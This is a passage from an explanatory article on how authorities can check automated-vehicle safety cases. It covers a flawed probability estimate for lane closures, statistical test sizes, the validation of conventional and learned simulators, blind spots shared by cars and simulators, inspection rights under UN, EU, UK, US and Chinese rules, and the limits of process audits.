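$$P(\text{enter}) = P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{no question} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}.$$

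The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor should be the share of *missed* closures at which the car stays silent, but the maker measured it on closures that the car found unclear. A car may miss a closure because it classifies the lane as clearly open, and then it has no reason to ask. If every miss happens this way, the second factor is 1 and the car enters 1 in 100 closures, twenty times the claimed rate.

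Confirmatory tests would probably not expose this. If the car actually enters 1 closure in 100 and the assessor stages 50, it will pass all of them 61% of the time. The assessor would need about 6,000 closures without an entry to support the maker's figure directly. The draft guidance doesn't set such numbers. A revision to the part on testing the car's emergency fallback removed references to statistical methods for sample size, and that part now encourages the maker to justify the number it chose.

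The assessor can do better by testing the weakest belief, which here means collecting closures the car is known to have missed and checking how often it asked for help at them. A hundred of these would be more useful than thousands of ordinary approaches. The safety case makes this possible because it sets out the steps of the argument. A list of test results would not have shown that the second factor came from the wrong closures.

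The fourth row has the same weakness as Waymo's count of school buses, because the car can't report a closure it didn't detect. Road crews' incident logs could supply the missing cases.

### When to believe a simulator

Makers run most of their tests in simulation because nobody can stage 6,000 lane closures on a track. Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, in *Using simulation*, count simulation among the most important means of assurance for machine learning in control systems. The UN rules accept it only if the maker shows that the simulator is credible, a condition UN News (2026) describes as strict.

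Under earlier UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles, a simulator's credibility depends on what it can do, how accurate it is, whether its code and data are correct, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, also sets criteria for accepting results from virtual tests.

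The core of the exercise is a comparison with reality. A tester might proceed like this:

1. Stage 30 lane closures on a track and measure how much room the car leaves when it passes the cones.
2. Rebuild each closure in the simulator, with the same speed, light and cone positions, and run the same software.
3. Subtract the real gap from the simulated one in each pair.
4. Use the differences to decide how large a margin a simulated run needs before it counts as a pass.

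Suppose the simulation overstates the gap by 0.2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, subtracting 0.8 metres from every simulated gap will leave it larger than the real gap in only about 2% of cases. A car that clears the cones by half a metre in simulation would then fail, because a real one might have hit them.

This margin holds only for closures like the 30 on the track. If those were all in daylight on dry asphalt, the assessor can infer little from it about a wet night, when headlights reflect off the road and the cones' bands. Under the draft UN guidance, virtual tests should stay within the scope and capability of the tools, so the assessor should ask under what conditions the maker compared the virtual tests with the track tests.

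A close match between the car's real and simulated paths can also be misleading. On an easy lane closure, the car might keep to the correct lane in both tests even though it recognised the cones in only one. A stricter test would compare intermediate results, checking whether the software detected the same objects in the same frame with about the same confidence. For an end-to-end network, the tester could fit a probe on real scenes and check whether it also works on simulated ones. If it doesn't, the network probably represents the two kinds of scene differently.

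ISO, the international standards body, has guidelines for qualifying a virtual test environment as a whole. They cover both "open-loop" tests, where the scene plays out regardless of what the car does, and "closed-loop" tests, where the scene responds to the car. They don't cover validating individual parts, such as the simulated sensors or the vehicle's motion, or evaluating the driving system, so those have to be done separately.

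### When the simulator has learned its world

In a conventional simulator, a programmer puts the worker behind the digger and decides when he comes out. The simulator tracks his position even when no camera can see him, so a tester can say for certain whether the car should have expected him.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. It can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet has hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This addresses a weakness of conventional simulators, which contain only what somebody thought to build. Engineers can alter a scene by changing the car's actions, the layout or a written description.

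But a generated scene may not contain a worker once he is out of sight. The simulator produces what a camera would probably record next, so it has to keep track of him while he is hidden in order to draw him again. The same four-part test therefore applies to the simulator as to the car. If the simulator loses track of the worker, he never steps out, and the car gets full marks for a closure at which it should have braked. If he reappears two metres from where he could have walked, the car may fail because of the simulator's error.

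WorldLens, a benchmark published in December 2025, scores research models of this kind on how the generated video looks, whether a consistent 3D scene can be rebuilt from it, whether the scene responds properly to driving actions, how useful it is for other driving tasks, and how people rate it. No model did best on everything. Models with convincing textures often broke the laws of physics, while those with stable geometry were weaker on behaviour. The results don't cover Waymo's simulator, which may well be better, but they show that an assessor shouldn't accept a generated scene just because it looks real.

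Comparing a simulator with a track also provides somewhat weaker evidence when the simulator is learned. Once a programmer sets the friction of a wet road correctly, it is right for every wet road in the simulator, but a learned simulator that matches reality in 30 closures might still get the next one wrong, for the same reason that a driving network might. Small changes in the written description could also change far more than the tester intended. If a test is meant to remove only the arrow board, someone would have to check that the cones hadn't moved.

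### One blind spot in two networks

The most serious problem arises when the car and the simulator were trained on the same recordings. Suppose a worker walks out from behind a machine at 1 in 2,000 real closures, but the company's recordings contain very few examples because its cars usually avoid roadworks. The simulator then produces the event at only 1 in 200,000 closures. The car has learned from the same recordings that workers who go behind machines stay there, and it fails to brake in time for one in five of those who walk back out.

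| In 100,000 closures | On the road | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks out | 50 | 0.5 |
| Car hits the worker | 10 | 0.1 |

With an average of 0.1 collisions in 100,000 simulated closures, the maker has a 90% chance of seeing none. Running ten times as many closures would raise the expected number to one, but the maker would still underestimate the danger a hundredfold.

Engineers can have a simulator generate a rare event as often as they need, but they can't be sure the simulated event is realistic. A simulator trained on thousands of pedestrians at crosswalks, and almost no workers beside diggers, might generate a worker who pauses and looks before he steps out. A car could handle him very well and still do badly with a real worker walking backwards with a hose.

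Conventional simulators can share blind spots with a car too. If the same engineers wrote the driving software and the test scenes, any situation they never thought of will be missing from both. Uber's design did not properly account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and a test library by the same team might have left them out as well. A learned simulator could help by generating scenes that no engineer would have written. Its own blind spots are harder to find, though, because nobody can read through a list of its scenes.

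An assessor can reduce the problem by using evidence from elsewhere. The assessor could compare how workers move in the simulator with footage of real workers from highway cameras or another company's cars. A few scenes staged on a track with a dummy would test the car without the simulator. The maker could also withhold some of its recordings from the car's training and others from the simulator's. For any of these checks, the assessor needs to know which data was used for the car and which for the simulator. The drafting group has at least received a proposal on assessing datasets, the *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) from WMG at the University of Warwick.

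### What other rules let outsiders inspect

The UN texts sit among older standards and national laws, which differ a good deal in whom they let in.

| Rule or standard | What an outsider may inspect |
|---|---|
| UL 4600, a US standard for safety cases | An independent assessor reviews the case, under an arrangement with the maker |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Nothing by right, though it tells makers what evidence to assemble about data and training |
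| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Officials can demand information, and inspectors can investigate incidents |
| California's permits | The DMV can make the return of a permit depend on evidence |
| China's planned national rule | More detailed provisions than the UN text, by China's account |

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020. It sets no pass mark for driving, but its long lists of things that a safety case should address make it harder for a company to leave out an awkward topic unnoticed. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers learned components in more detail. It could give an assessor good questions about how a network learned to recognise cones, but a company that follows it needn't show anyone the answers.

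Britain's inspectors are meant to find out how an incident happened without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. The details of the British scheme are not yet final. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) deals with how to set the safety standard and how to identify the behaviour of careful and competent drivers.

California's power is strongest after something has gone wrong, as Waymo's loss of freeway access showed. China told the UN working group in January that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds further provisions. None of these arrangements, as described here, gives the public the underlying evidence.

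### Auditing the maker instead of the car

The emphasis on safety management makes sense because an assessor can examine one version of the software for a few months, but the maker will release many more. If the company reliably looks for hazards, investigates near misses and tests each change, every later version benefits. Aviation has long worked roughly this way.

Past failures support the case for audits, because checks on a company's procedures could have led directly to faults in the car's model. An audit of Uber's risk analysis could have exposed the gap for people crossing away from crosswalks. Before Waymo's August 2025 release, an auditor could have asked which tests the company repeats when it changes how the car predicts other road users, and whether those tests include school buses.

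The objection is that an audit certifies the maker's diligence rather than the car's understanding. A careful company can follow every procedure and still train a network that mistakes orange shirts for people, because its engineers will have looked only for the faults they could imagine. Waymo has a safety board, a published method and a detailed safety case, and its cars still drove into closed lanes after a repair. An excellent process makes a serious flaw less likely in any given release, but an outsider can't use it to identify which release has one.

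Audits can also end up checking paperwork rather than substance. The draft UN guidance referred to "effective" communication channels inside and outside the company. A revision proposed in July 2026, to streamline the text, drops that word and says the point "focuses on the existence of communication channels". A companion proposal replaces the expectation that staff competence be actively developed through structured training with a check on whether training plans exist and are maintained. The change is practical, because an auditor can verify that a plan exists much more easily than whether it works, but a company with a weak safety culture can also produce a plan.

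The better defence of process audits is that the authority can combine them with its own tests. Because it also holds the safety case, it can pick a claim such as the 95% of unclear closures, ask how the company arrived at it, and then stage scenes that could prove it wrong. How well this works will depend on the authority's skill and budget, and on whether anyone checks the authority. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor-vehicle administrators, asked NHTSA to add public summaries, periodic updates and independent review of safety cases if it brings the UN framework into American law. If a public summary listed the unverified beliefs, road crews or rival engineers could point out any they know to be false.
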